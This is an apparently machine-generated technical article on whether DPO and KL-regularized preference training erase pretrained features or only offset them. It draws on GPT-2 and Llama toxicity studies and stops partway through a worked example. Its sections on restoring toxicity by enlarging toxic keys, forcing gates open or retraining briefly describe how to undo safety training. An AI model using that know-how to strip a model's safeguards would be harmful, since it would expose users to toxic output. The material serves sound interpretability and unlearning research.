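# Why KL-regularized preference training adds offsets instead of erasing pretrained features

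## What preference training optimizes, and what it would mean to erase a feature

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers train it in stages. During pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and picks up facts, skills and a good deal of unpleasant material. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example prompts with good answers. Preference training usually follows. People, or another model used in their place, compare two answers to the same prompt, and the training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely.

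Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the effect of training after pretraining with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has only been pretrained, outputs George W. Bush's name, then drifts to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which also went through the later stages, outputs Bush's name and dates in office, then stops. The comparison doesn't show what happened inside the network to the material that the model no longer outputs.

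Suppose a pretrained model readily produces insults but stops after preference training. The pretrained network had a *feature* for insults, meaning a direction or set of weights that responds to or promotes them. Preference training may have caused *erasure*, a change to the weights that neither a small edit nor brief retraining can undo. Or it may have added an *offset*, a learned shift in the model's internal activations that stops the feature from firing or outweighs its effect but leaves it in the weights. The difference matters because anyone who can edit or retrain the model could restore the old behaviour if the feature was only offset.

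### The objective and the DPO loss

In the classic recipe, developers first use the human comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that gives a score $r(x,y)$ to an answer $y$ for a prompt $x$. They fit it so that the probability of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ equals $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This is the Bradley-Terry model of preferences. Then they tune the language model itself. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal of that last step as

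$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with weights $\theta$, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of prompts. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over answers that the model in training has just produced (*on-policy* answers). The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before preference training. The second term is the KL penalty. It contains the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the model's own answers and is zero when the two models agree exactly. If the model in training gives an answer a hundred times the probability that the reference does, each draw of that answer adds $\log 100$, about 4.6,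 to the average. The number $\beta$ converts this into units of reward, so with $\beta=0.1$ the answer needs about 0.46 more reward to offset the penalty. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on the sort of text it was fitted to, so a language model whose outputs differ greatly from that text can get high scores for bad answers. Without the penalty, the model may also collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training that the first work of this kind on language models used a feedback controller to adjust the penalty's strength, $\beta$, during training and keep the KL near a target. Later practice settled on a small fixed value, and many recent recipes for reasoning models and tool-using agents drop the penalty, including those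 for GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3. "KL-regularized" therefore describes one common form of training, and a current model may never have gone through it.

The KL penalty compares the trained model's output probabilities with the reference model's. No term in the objective measures how far a weight or an activation has moved, so two networks with the same outputs get the same score even if their weights and activations differ.

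Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches for the same goal without a separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution, the reference model's distribution tilted towards high-reward answers, and Rafailov and colleagues turn that solution around so that the reward appears as a function of the two models' probabilities. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that developers can minimize directly on pairs of a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$:

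$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Dividing the quantity inside $\sigma$ by $\beta$ gives the *margin*, which is how much more training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one, relative to the reference. Training starts with the model equal to the reference, so the margin is 0 and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. With $\beta=0.1$, a margin of 20 lowers the loss to about 0.13. The loss depends only on the margin, so raising the preferred answer's log-probability by 5 and lowering the rejected one's by 15 gives the same loss as lowering the preferred answer's by 5 and the rejected one's by 25.

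Minimizing the DPO loss and maximizing the KL-regularized objective lead to the same model if people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula and the preference pairs are plentiful and cover every answer the model might give. Real datasets fall short of these conditions. DPO never computes a KL divergence; *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the constraint as implicit in the use of the reference model. The loss evaluates the trained and reference models only on the answers in the dataset, so it does not directly penalize drift on other text.

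### Where a feature sits in a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stack in terms of a *residual stream*, a vector at each token position that starts as an encoding of the token. Each layer computes an output from the stream and adds it back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original encoding and the outputs of all earlier layers. A layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer adds its opposite. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into next-token probabilities.

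There are two types of layer. Attention layers carry information from one token position to another. MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron, also known as feed-forward layers) work on each position by itself, and most of the features in later sections live there. Leaving out constant terms, the output of an MLP layer for a stream vector $\mathbf{x}$ is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x})=\sum_i m_i\,\mathbf{v}_i,\qquad m_i=f(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{k}_i).$$

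Each $\mathbf{v}_i$ is a *value vector*, a fixed set of weights that the layer can write into the stream, and is paired with a *key vector* $\mathbf{k}_i$. The layer takes the dot product of the stream and $\mathbf{k}_i$, then applies a simple function $f$ to get the coefficient $m_i$, which sets how strongly the layer writes $\mathbf{v}_i$ for a given input.

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and had annotators look for patterns in the text that activates them. The annotators found at least one recognizable pattern for every key. A key in layer 13 responded to text that ends in a time range, such as "from 7:00 pm Friday until", and one in layer 16 responded to text about television shows. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) then studied the value vectors in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers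 Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. One value vector in GPT-2 raises the probability of "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". The weights determine which tokens a value vector promotes, and the prompt changes only its coefficient. The method leaves a lot unexplained, since annotators could tie only about 37% of the top tokens of GPT-2's value vectors to a concept, compared with 16% for random vectors.

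The formula shows how a feature can become inactive while its own weights stay the same. Suppose the stream's dot product with $\mathbf{k}_i$ is 3 and $f$ is the ReLU function, which passes positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The layer then writes $3\mathbf{v}_i$. If earlier layers add an offset to the stream whose dot product with $\mathbf{k}_i$ is −3.5, the total becomes −0.5 and the coefficient becomes zero. The layer now writes nothing from this value vector, although $\mathbf{k}_i$ and $\mathbf{v}_i$ have not changed. A later layer could instead add an offset of $-3\mathbf{v}_i$ to cancel the original output. Erasing the feature would require changing $\mathbf{k}_i$ and $\mathbf{v}_i$, along with any other weights that hold the same content.

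### Telling an offset from erasure

A model's outputs alone can't show whether training erased a feature or only suppressed it. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, show this in a network small enough to trace completely, an autoencoder whose encoder compresses 16 input features into 4 numbers, from which the network reconstructs them. They trained it to stop reconstructing one feature, B. In one version they froze the encoder. B's output then fell to chance at distinguishing inputs with B from inputs without it (a score of 0.50, where 1 is perfect), and restoring a single bias term to its old value raised the score to 0.82. In another version they let the encoder change too, at the same learning rate. The same repair then left the score at 0.50, and the score of a simple classifier reading the four internal numbers dropped from 0.87 to 0.51, although more flexible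 classifiers still detected traces of B. This tiny network proves nothing about language models by itself, but in a large network, too, the absence of a feature from the output doesn't imply that the feature is gone.

Four further tests look past the output.

| Test | Points to an offset | Points to erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the weights before and after | The feature's key and value vectors barely differ; the changes that silence it lie elsewhere | Those vectors have themselves changed beyond recognition |
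| Compare activations on the same prompts | The stream reaching the key has shifted, or a later layer cancels the feature; with the old stream put back, the layer writes the feature again | The layer fails to write the feature even from the old stream |
| Make a small edit | Restoring a bias or rescaling a few vectors brings the behaviour back, and only where it belongs | No small edit does |
| Retrain briefly | The behaviour returns, also on cases outside the retraining data | It returns no faster than in a model that never had it |

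Each can mislead. Comparing weights requires that someone has located the feature, and a model may hold the same content in several places. Comparing activations requires a baseline. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, supply one for *unlearning*, which is training meant to remove specific knowledge. They copy internal states from a model that never saw the target data into a model that did, layer by layer, and record how much the log-probability of the right answer drops. They then repeat this with states from the unlearned model. The ratio of the two drops gives a score from 0 (knowledge intact) to 1 (erased), and among 20 measures it was the best at separating models that had seen the data from models that hadn't. But an offset could also produce a high score, because copying shifted activations also lowers the probability of the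 right answer, even if the weights still hold the knowledge. And for something learned in pretraining, such as toxic language, there is rarely a comparison model that never saw it. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) concludes that no true oracle exists for what a model's weights contain.

A small edit can appear to recover a feature without doing so. Samanta and colleagues also tried flipping B's suppressed score to a positive number. The output increased, but it increased more for inputs that lacked B, so the edit had recovered nothing useful.

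Retraining might simply teach the model the material again. To avoid this problem, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used facts that do not help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events. After unlearning all of the facts, they retrained the model on four fifths of them and tested it on the rest. For knowledge from pretraining, this recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy with every unlearning method they tried, so most of the information was still in the weights. They prefer this test to measuring how fast a model relearns, because nobody knows what speed would prove removal. Preference training does not aim to remove knowledge, as these methods do, so it is less likely to cause wholesale erasure.

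The outcome can also fall between erasure and suppression. On Llama models, *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) reports an accuracy after relearning of 70–76% for earlier erasure methods and 35% for its own. Papers also define erasure differently. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts a capability as erased once no prompt, password or trigger brings it out, even if light fine-tuning can. By the stricter definition above, much of that would still be suppression. A selective recovery shows that the feature was there, but a failed one doesn't show that it was erased, because the experimenter may have tried the wrong edit. Deeb and Roger point to models that could be made to reveal the knowledge with hand-written prompts, even though classifiers trained on the activations found little.

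### The argument in three claims

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to train GPT-2 to avoid toxic text, found that the training added an offset, and conjectured that the KL term was responsible. The fuller argument for expecting offsets from preference training consists of three claims, any of which could be true without the others.

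1. The KL penalty favours offsets. A model that has to stay near the reference does best to keep its pretrained machinery and add a correction. In the 2024 paper's version, the penalty discourages each weight from moving far. That is a step beyond the objective, which charges for changed outputs and leaves weights alone.
2. Small or low-rank changes suffice. Many tiny adjustments, or an adjustment along only a few independent directions in each weight matrix, can add up to a large change in what the model outputs, so training need not rewrite the feature.
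3. The gradient fades once outputs change. In DPO the push on the weights weakens as the margin grows, and training may run out of force before it has done anything to the feature itself.

If the second and third claims are enough to produce offsets, training without a KL penalty should produce them too, and the first claim would no longer be needed to explain them. The sections below test each claim on concrete cases.

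## GPT-2 trained against toxic text: the offset, and the conjecture that KL causes it

Lee and colleagues found the offset in GPT-2 medium, a model released in 2019 with 24 layers and about 355 million weights. Before training it with DPO, they located weights that promote toxic text so they could check afterwards what training did to them.

### Finding the toxic vectors

Lee and colleagues first trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that works on a model's activations. It averages the last layer's residual stream over the tokens of a text, then uses the dot product of that average with a learned vector to estimate the probability that the text is toxic. They trained the probe on 90% of a collection of 561,808 online comments labeled for toxicity, and it classified 94% of the rest correctly. The further a text's average extends in the direction of the learned vector, the more likely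 the text is to be toxic.

A probe can detect information that the model never uses to generate text, so Lee and colleagues next looked for weights that push the model's activations in the probe's direction. GPT-2 medium has 4,096 value vectors in each layer. They kept the 128 with the highest cosine similarity to the probe (1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones), then listed the tokens that individual vectors promote. One vector in layer 19 promotes swear words, one in layer 12 promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and one in layer 16 promotes "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward".

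These vectors affect what the model writes. Lee and colleagues gave GPT-2 a set of 1,199 prompts known to draw extremely toxic text from language models and scored the continuations with Perspective API, an automated toxicity detector. The average score was 0.453. Subtracting a multiple of the layer-19 vector from the stream in the last layer lowered it to 0.305, and subtracting the probe vector instead lowered it to 0.245.

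### What DPO changed

Lee and colleagues generated 24,576 pairs of continuations to Wikipedia sentences as training data. GPT-2 produced the preferred continuation in each pair by choosing the most probable token at every step. They generated the rejected one with PPLM, which shifts a model's activations during generation towards whatever a classifier detects. They used the toxicity probe as the classifier.

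Both continuations therefore come from GPT-2 and differ mainly in toxicity. This makes a small correction more likely, because the model already produces the preferred text. The difference in toxicity also builds the probe's direction into the training data, so it is unsurprising that DPO moved the model along that direction.

| GPT-2 medium | Toxicity | Perplexity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 21.7 | 0.193 |
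| Layer-19 toxic vector subtracted | 0.305 | 23.30 | 0.192 |
| Probe vector subtracted | 0.245 | 23.56 | 0.193 |
| After DPO | 0.208 | 23.34 | 0.195 |
| After DPO, with seven toxic keys enlarged | 0.458 | 23.30 | 0.195 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, here from Wikipedia, so lower is better. F1 measures how many tokens the model's continuation of a Wikipedia sentence shares with the original continuation. DPO cut toxicity by more than half but raised perplexity by about 8%, and F1 hardly changed.

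The change in a single prediction can be slight. Given "You are such a piece of", the original GPT-2 ranks a swear word first and "work" second. After DPO, "work" is first, "art" is second, and the swear word drops only to third.

DPO barely changed the model's weights. Lee and colleagues compared every parameter before and after training and found cosine similarities above 0.99 throughout. The average norm difference was below 0.00001 everywhere except in the final conversion to tokens, where it was below 0.001. The toxic key and value vectors also barely changed. Comparing weights is the first of the tests for telling an offset from erasure, and the result here clearly indicates an offset.

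What did change was how strongly the toxic vectors fired. On the same 1,199 prompts, the average coefficients of the most toxic value vectors dropped after DPO. Since their keys were almost the same as before, the stream reaching those keys must have moved. Lee and colleagues measured this shift just before the MLP layer $\ell$, as

$$\delta_{\mathbf{x}}^{\ell}=\mathbf{x}^{\ell}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\mathbf{x}^{\ell}_{\mathrm{GPT2}}.$$

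At layer 19, training shifts the residual stream in much the same direction for different prompts. This shift, called the offset, moves the stream out of the region where the layer's most toxic vector activates. Similar shifts occur in layers 12, 13 and 18.

### How the offset is built

To find the source of the shift, Lee and colleagues looked at how DPO had changed the value vectors in earlier layers. They expected the changes to point the same way as the shift, but in the layers approaching layer 19, most of the value vectors had moved in the opposite direction.

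GPT-2's activation function explains this. GPT-2 uses GeLU, which is smoother than ReLU and returns a small negative number instead of zero when its input is moderately negative. A neuron here is one key vector together with its value vector. On any given token, most neurons are inactive, with coefficients slightly below zero, and a negative coefficient reverses the direction of whatever it multiplies. If a neuron's coefficient is −0.1 and training moves its value vector by 0.001 against the direction of the shift, the layer's output moves by 0.0001 along it. Thousands of these tiny contributions together move the residual stream away from the toxic keys.

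The reversal follows from ordinary gradient descent. Let $\mathbf{g}$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output at some token, so that the loss falls when the output moves along $-\mathbf{g}$. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to a value vector $\mathbf{v}_i$ is $m_i\mathbf{g}$. A descent step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the vector, and through it the layer's output, by

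$$\Delta\mathbf{v}_i=-\eta\,m_i\,\mathbf{g},\qquad m_i\,\Delta\mathbf{v}_i=-\eta\,m_i^2\,\mathbf{g}.$$

When $m_i$ is negative, the value vector moves along $+\mathbf{g}$, but its effect on the output is still along $-\mathbf{g}$ because $m_i$ is squared in the second expression. Every neuron with a nonzero coefficient therefore contributes in the same direction. With ReLU, the inactive neurons would have had coefficients of exactly zero, and their value vectors would have received no gradient from that token. The choice of activation function thus helps explain why so many neurons take part. The derivation doesn't involve a KL penalty.

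The evidence that changes in earlier value vectors cause the shift is only geometric. Lee and colleagues showed that these changes point in the right direction to produce the shift, but they did not restore only those vectors to their old values and check whether the shift disappeared.

### Bringing the toxicity back

If the toxic vectors are intact, a small edit should reactivate them. Lee and colleagues took the seven MLP vectors most similar to the probe and multiplied their keys by 10. Toxicity rose from 0.208 to 0.458, about the level of the original model, while perplexity and F1 stayed at their post-DPO levels.

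They describe the edit as enlarging the regions of the stream in which the toxic vectors fire, but the formula for the coefficient, $m_i=f(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{k}_i)$, suggests a somewhat different reading. If we ignore the constant terms that the formula omits, multiplying a key by 10 multiplies the dot product by 10 without changing its sign, so a neuron that DPO has silenced on some token stays silent. Where the neuron still fires, it now fires at least ten times as strongly. The edit therefore outweighs the offset without undoing it, and the close match with the original score probably depends partly on the choice of seven vectors and a factor of 10. The result is still good evidence that the vectors survived, because enlarging their keys would be unlikely to restore toxic text if their values no longer promoted it.

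In a later version of the paper, Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama2-7b, a larger model whose MLP layers have gates, a second set of weights that can block a value vector. DPO lowered this model's toxicity from 0.359 to 0.138, again with cosine similarities above 0.99 for every parameter. The toxic vectors survived and were again less active, but the mechanism differed from GPT-2's. The opposing changes in earlier value vectors were absent, and the gates and the quantities they control had both dropped for the toxic vectors. Forcing as few as eight gates open raised toxicity to 0.217, and tripling the gated quantities raised it to 0.244. These edits restored only about a third and a half, respectively, of the toxicity DPO had removed.

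### The conjecture about KL

Lee and colleagues hypothesize that the changes in GPT-2 are small and spread over all layers because of the KL-divergence term common in preference training. This term, they write, "discourages each weight from shifting too drastically", which preserves what the model learned in pretraining. They add that ordinary fine-tuning typically lacks this term, which may be why other researchers had found larger changes confined to a few places.

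The conjecture is about the size and location of the changes, not about whether the toxic vectors would have disappeared without a KL term. The paper doesn't test the conjecture, since neither version includes a run that removes the KL constraint or varies its strength. The DPO loss it uses has no separate KL term, only the implicit constraint from the reference model.

The training settings in the appendix suggest a simpler reason for the small changes. Lee and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000001, a $\beta$ of 0.1 and batches of four pairs. They stopped when the loss on held-out pairs no longer improved, after about 6,000 pairs (6,700 in the later version). The appendix doesn't give the number of updates, but 6,000 pairs in batches of four make about 1,500.

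The optimizer was RMSprop, which divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size. According to the documentation for PyTorch's *torch.optim.RMSprop*, a standard implementation, the effective learning rate is $\gamma/(\sqrt{v}+\epsilon)$, where $\gamma$ is the learning rate, $v$ is the running average of the squared gradient, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. A weight whose gradient keeps the same size and sign therefore moves by about $\gamma$ per update. With $\gamma$ set to one millionth, it would move about 0.0015 over 1,500 updates, or slightly more because the first few steps are larger.

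A vector's cosine similarity with its original value stays above 0.99 if it changes by less than about 14% of its length. A change of 0.0015 in every weight therefore can't take the cosine below 0.99 if the weights' typical size is above roughly 0.011. For such vectors, the learning rate and the number of updates would keep the cosine high under any loss, with or without a KL term.

The weights seem to have moved much less than that. If the reported difference of 0.00001 is an average per weight, then after 1,500 steps a typical weight ended up within about ten full steps of where it started. Most of its steps must have been small or cancelled each other out. A pull towards the reference model might contribute to that, but so would ordinary noise from batch to batch.

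The gradient of the DPO loss contains $\beta$ as a constant factor, which RMSprop divides out, so $\beta$ only affects when the loss levels off. A smaller $\beta$ requires a larger margin before that happens, which leaves the weights more room to move. The small learning rate and early stop explain the near-identical weights in GPT-2 just as well as the KL conjecture does, so those weights are not evidence for the conjecture.

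### Wrappers: the old ability survives ordinary fine-tuning

Lee and colleagues draw their contrast with *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023). Jain, Kirk and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning, training small transformers further on a smaller dataset at a lower learning rate, with tasks simple enough to check exactly.

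In Jain and colleagues' main experiment, a transformer learned to count how often a given letter occurs in a string. In one version of pretraining, it was almost always asked to count the letter *a*. Fine-tuning then trained it to count *b*, using strings that often contained one more *b* than *a*. For those strings, the model could get the right answer by counting *a* as before and adding one. Jain and colleagues call such an addition a *wrapper*, a small transformation on top of an ability the model still has. They could often trace the wrapper to specific neurons or layers in the second half of the model.

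To test for a wrapper, they deleted the neurons whose removal most improved the model's performance on the original task. After fine-tuning at a hundredth of the pretraining learning rate, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count a's and made it worse at the new task. A linear probe could still read the number of a's from the residual stream. In the setting where the model had seldom counted b's before, fine-tuning at a tenth of the pretraining rate preserved less of the old ability, and the probe's accuracy dropped.

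Jain and colleagues got similar results from small language models that write children's stories. They pretrained these models to include features such as plot twists on request, then fine-tuned them to leave twists out. With one fine-tuning method, the share of stories with a twist fell to 12%, then rose to 56% after 30 steps of retraining on twists. A control model pretrained without twists also started at 12% but reached only 31% in those 30 steps. By 3,000 steps the control had caught up. The fine-tuned model's faster early recovery suggests that it still had much of what it needed to write twists.

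In these experiments, an old ability survived a kind of training that typically has no KL term. That counts against any argument that pretrained features escape erasure because of the KL penalty. The narrower conjecture, that the penalty spreads the changes over many layers, could still be true.

The two studies behind that conjecture measured different things, however. Jain and colleagues looked at how few neurons they had to delete to recover the old task, while Lee and colleagues looked at how the weight changes were distributed. A model can have widely distributed changes and still respond to a small edit, as GPT-2 did when enlarging seven keys brought its toxicity back. The studies also differ in their models, tasks, loss functions and learning rates, so a real difference in where the changes fall would have several possible causes besides the KL term.

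### A broader offset

The mechanism that Andrew Lee and colleagues described for GPT-2 is only part of what DPO does. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, trained GPT-2 medium, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B on the same 24,576 pairs. In a 2025 revision, they measured how much of the fall in toxicity comes from lower activation of toxic neurons.

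They used activation patching: they ran the original model on the toxicity prompts but set the coefficients of certain neurons to their average values after DPO. For each model, they patched the 256 neurons whose value vectors are most similar to a toxicity probe. If lower activation of toxic neurons explained the effect of DPO, patching them alone should lower toxicity about as much as DPO does. The scores below come from Detoxify, a different toxicity detector, so they aren't comparable with the earlier scores.

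| Model | Original | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's reduction | Four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% | 0.138 |

Most of the effect comes from outside the toxic neurons, which account for about a quarter of it in GPT-2 and almost none in Llama and Gemma. The exact share depends on the method. An earlier workshop version, *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* (2024), attributed 31.8% of the reduction to deactivated toxic neurons, based on how strongly neurons write in the probe's direction.

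Yang and colleagues found the rest spread over all the MLP layers. They calculated that, after DPO, between 52% and 58% of the neurons in each model write less in the toxic direction and the others write more. These changes largely cancel, leaving a net drop in toxicity. They sorted the neurons that write less into four groups, by whether the value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the coefficient was positive or negative before DPO.

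The original account covers only neurons with a toxic value vector and a positive coefficient. In GPT-2, these make up 6.9% of the neurons that write less toxicity after DPO, and patching all of them lowers toxicity from 0.545 to 0.407. The largest group, at 50.9%, has value vectors that point away from toxicity and had negative coefficients before DPO. A negative coefficient reverses the vector, so these neurons added a little toxicity, which DPO reduced by raising their coefficients. Patching both groups lowers toxicity to 0.216, close to DPO's 0.210.

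Patching all four groups lowers toxicity more than DPO does in GPT-2 and Mistral, and slightly less in Llama and Gemma. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the groups include every neuron that writes less in the toxic direction after DPO and leave out every neuron that writes more. That selection is probably why the patched models can beat DPO, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. The way they defined the groups also determines which way each group's coefficients moved. For example, if a neuron writes less in the toxic direction, and its value vector points that way and hasn't changed, its coefficient must have fallen. Across all neurons, the change in a neuron's coefficient had almost no correlation with how toxic its value vector was (0.004 at most). The drop in toxicity therefore comes from a slight bias toward lower toxicity across many changes that otherwise look close to random.

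In another experiment, Yang and colleagues started from the original models and used no information from the DPO-trained ones, so their choice of neurons didn't depend on what DPO had done. They chose 55% of the neurons in each group by their similarity to the probe and changed each chosen neuron's coefficient by 1%, in whichever direction reduces toxic writing. Toxicity fell to 0.203 in GPT-2 and 0.241 in Llama, about the same as with DPO, though the F1 scores were somewhat lower. Very small shifts in many neurons can therefore reduce toxicity about as much as DPO does, but the experiment doesn't prove that DPO works this way.

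In the original account, the offset moves the residual stream away from the keys that trigger toxic vectors. In the revised account based on these results, the offset also includes thousands of small changes that outweigh whatever the toxic vectors still add to the stream. The revised account fits the interpretation of the seven enlarged keys given above. If quieter toxic neurons are responsible for only a quarter of DPO's effect in GPT-2, returning them to normal should bring back about a quarter of the toxicity that DPO removed, whereas making them fire ten times as strongly brought back all of it.

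The revision does not weaken the evidence against erasure. In all four models, the value vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.99 with their originals, and the toxic ones are equally intact whether DPO has silenced or outweighed them.

Yang and colleagues write that the KL regularization is likely the reason the value vectors changed so little. The small learning rate is a weaker explanation for their runs than for the original one, because they used a rate of 0.00001, ten times as high, and allowed up to five passes through the data. Five full passes would have made several thousand updates, enough for a weight pushed steadily in one direction to move by several hundredths. They also gave the KL penalty its own coefficient, between 0.02 and 0.1 depending on the model, which they tuned to keep perplexity and F1 close to their original values. Since all four models had both this penalty and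 early stopping, we can't tell from these runs whether the penalty, early stopping, or gradients cancelling out between batches kept the value vectors in place.

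## A small model worked by hand: what the KL penalty prefers and what gradient descent prefers

We can separate the effect of the KL penalty from that of gradient descent by solving a small model by hand. We first work out which output probabilities score best under the KL-regularized objective.

### The best output probabilities

For a single prompt $x$, the objective can take a different form:

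$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]=-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big]+\beta\log Z(x),$$

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Rafailov and colleagues give the algebra in their appendix. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ add up to 1 and doesn't depend on the model being trained. A KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when $\pi=\pi^*$. Each answer's optimal probability is therefore its reference probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divided by $Z(x)$. Lambert calls this distribution the "reward-tilted reference" in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, the tenth lecture of his course.

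When we compare two answers, $Z(x)$ cancels:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}+\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}.$$

The left side is the log-odds of the two answers, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. At the optimum, it equals the reference model's log-odds plus a fixed amount, the reward gap divided by $\beta$.

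Suppose the reference model answers a prompt with an insult 10% of the time and a polite reply 90% of the time. The log-odds of the insult are $\log(0.10/0.90)$, about −2.2. If the polite reply's reward is 1 higher and $\beta$ is 0.1, the log-odds are 10 lower at the optimum, and the insult's probability falls to about 5 in a million. With $\beta=1$ they are only 1 lower, which leaves the insult at about 4%.

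The insult's probability never reaches zero, however large the (finite) reward gap. This is only a very weak guarantee that some of the old behaviour survives. In the example with $\beta=0.1$, removing the insult completely would lower the objective by only about half a millionth of a unit of reward. An answer that the model never gives adds nothing to the KL divergence, so the divergence comes only from raising the polite reply from 0.90 to 1, which adds $\log(1/0.90)$, or 0.105 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural). A transformer also gives every token a nonzero probability however it was trained, because of the function it uses to turn scores into probabilities.

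Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the same formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. For example, let the reward be the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, and set $\beta$ to 1. Then $\pi^*$ is the distribution of texts that the reference model would write, given that they are inoffensive. Without the penalty, the optimal policy would collapse, putting all its probability on the text with the highest reward, even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly.

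Korbak and colleagues note that there may be no setting of a real network's weights that reproduces $\pi^*$ exactly. Training also rarely reaches the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) treats the Bayesian result as only suggestive of what happens in practice, where an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the KL reaches a chosen threshold.

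### Many routes to the same outputs

The formula describes only the model's outputs, so an additive shift in log-odds need not correspond to an offset in the residual stream. Many different changes inside the model could produce the same outputs, and some methods produce them without changing the model. Korbak and colleagues point out that filtering a model's answers can imitate the posterior. One can sample from $\pi^*$ exactly by generating answers from the reference model until one is accepted, accepting each with probability $e^{(r-r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward.

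In small networks, outputs can reveal little about the mechanism that produced them. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compares a four-unit network with feedback loops to a chain without any. At a given response delay, the two map inputs to outputs identically, so no number of trials that set the input and read the output at that delay can tell them apart. Recording one internal unit for about 17 trials distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation of their behaviour. They found that several circuits inside a network could reproduce what it does.

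A KL penalty also depends only on the model's outputs, so it can favour an offset over erasure only if the two lead to different outputs on some prompt the penalty covers.

### An offset and erasure under the penalty

The following example is this text's own. Suppose a model often uses the word "pig" as an insult when it writes about quarrels. It also needs the word when it writes about farms. One feature promotes "pig" in both contexts, and developers want to stop the insult. Let the logit of "pig", here its log-odds against all other tokens combined, be

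$$z=4g-2-s.$$

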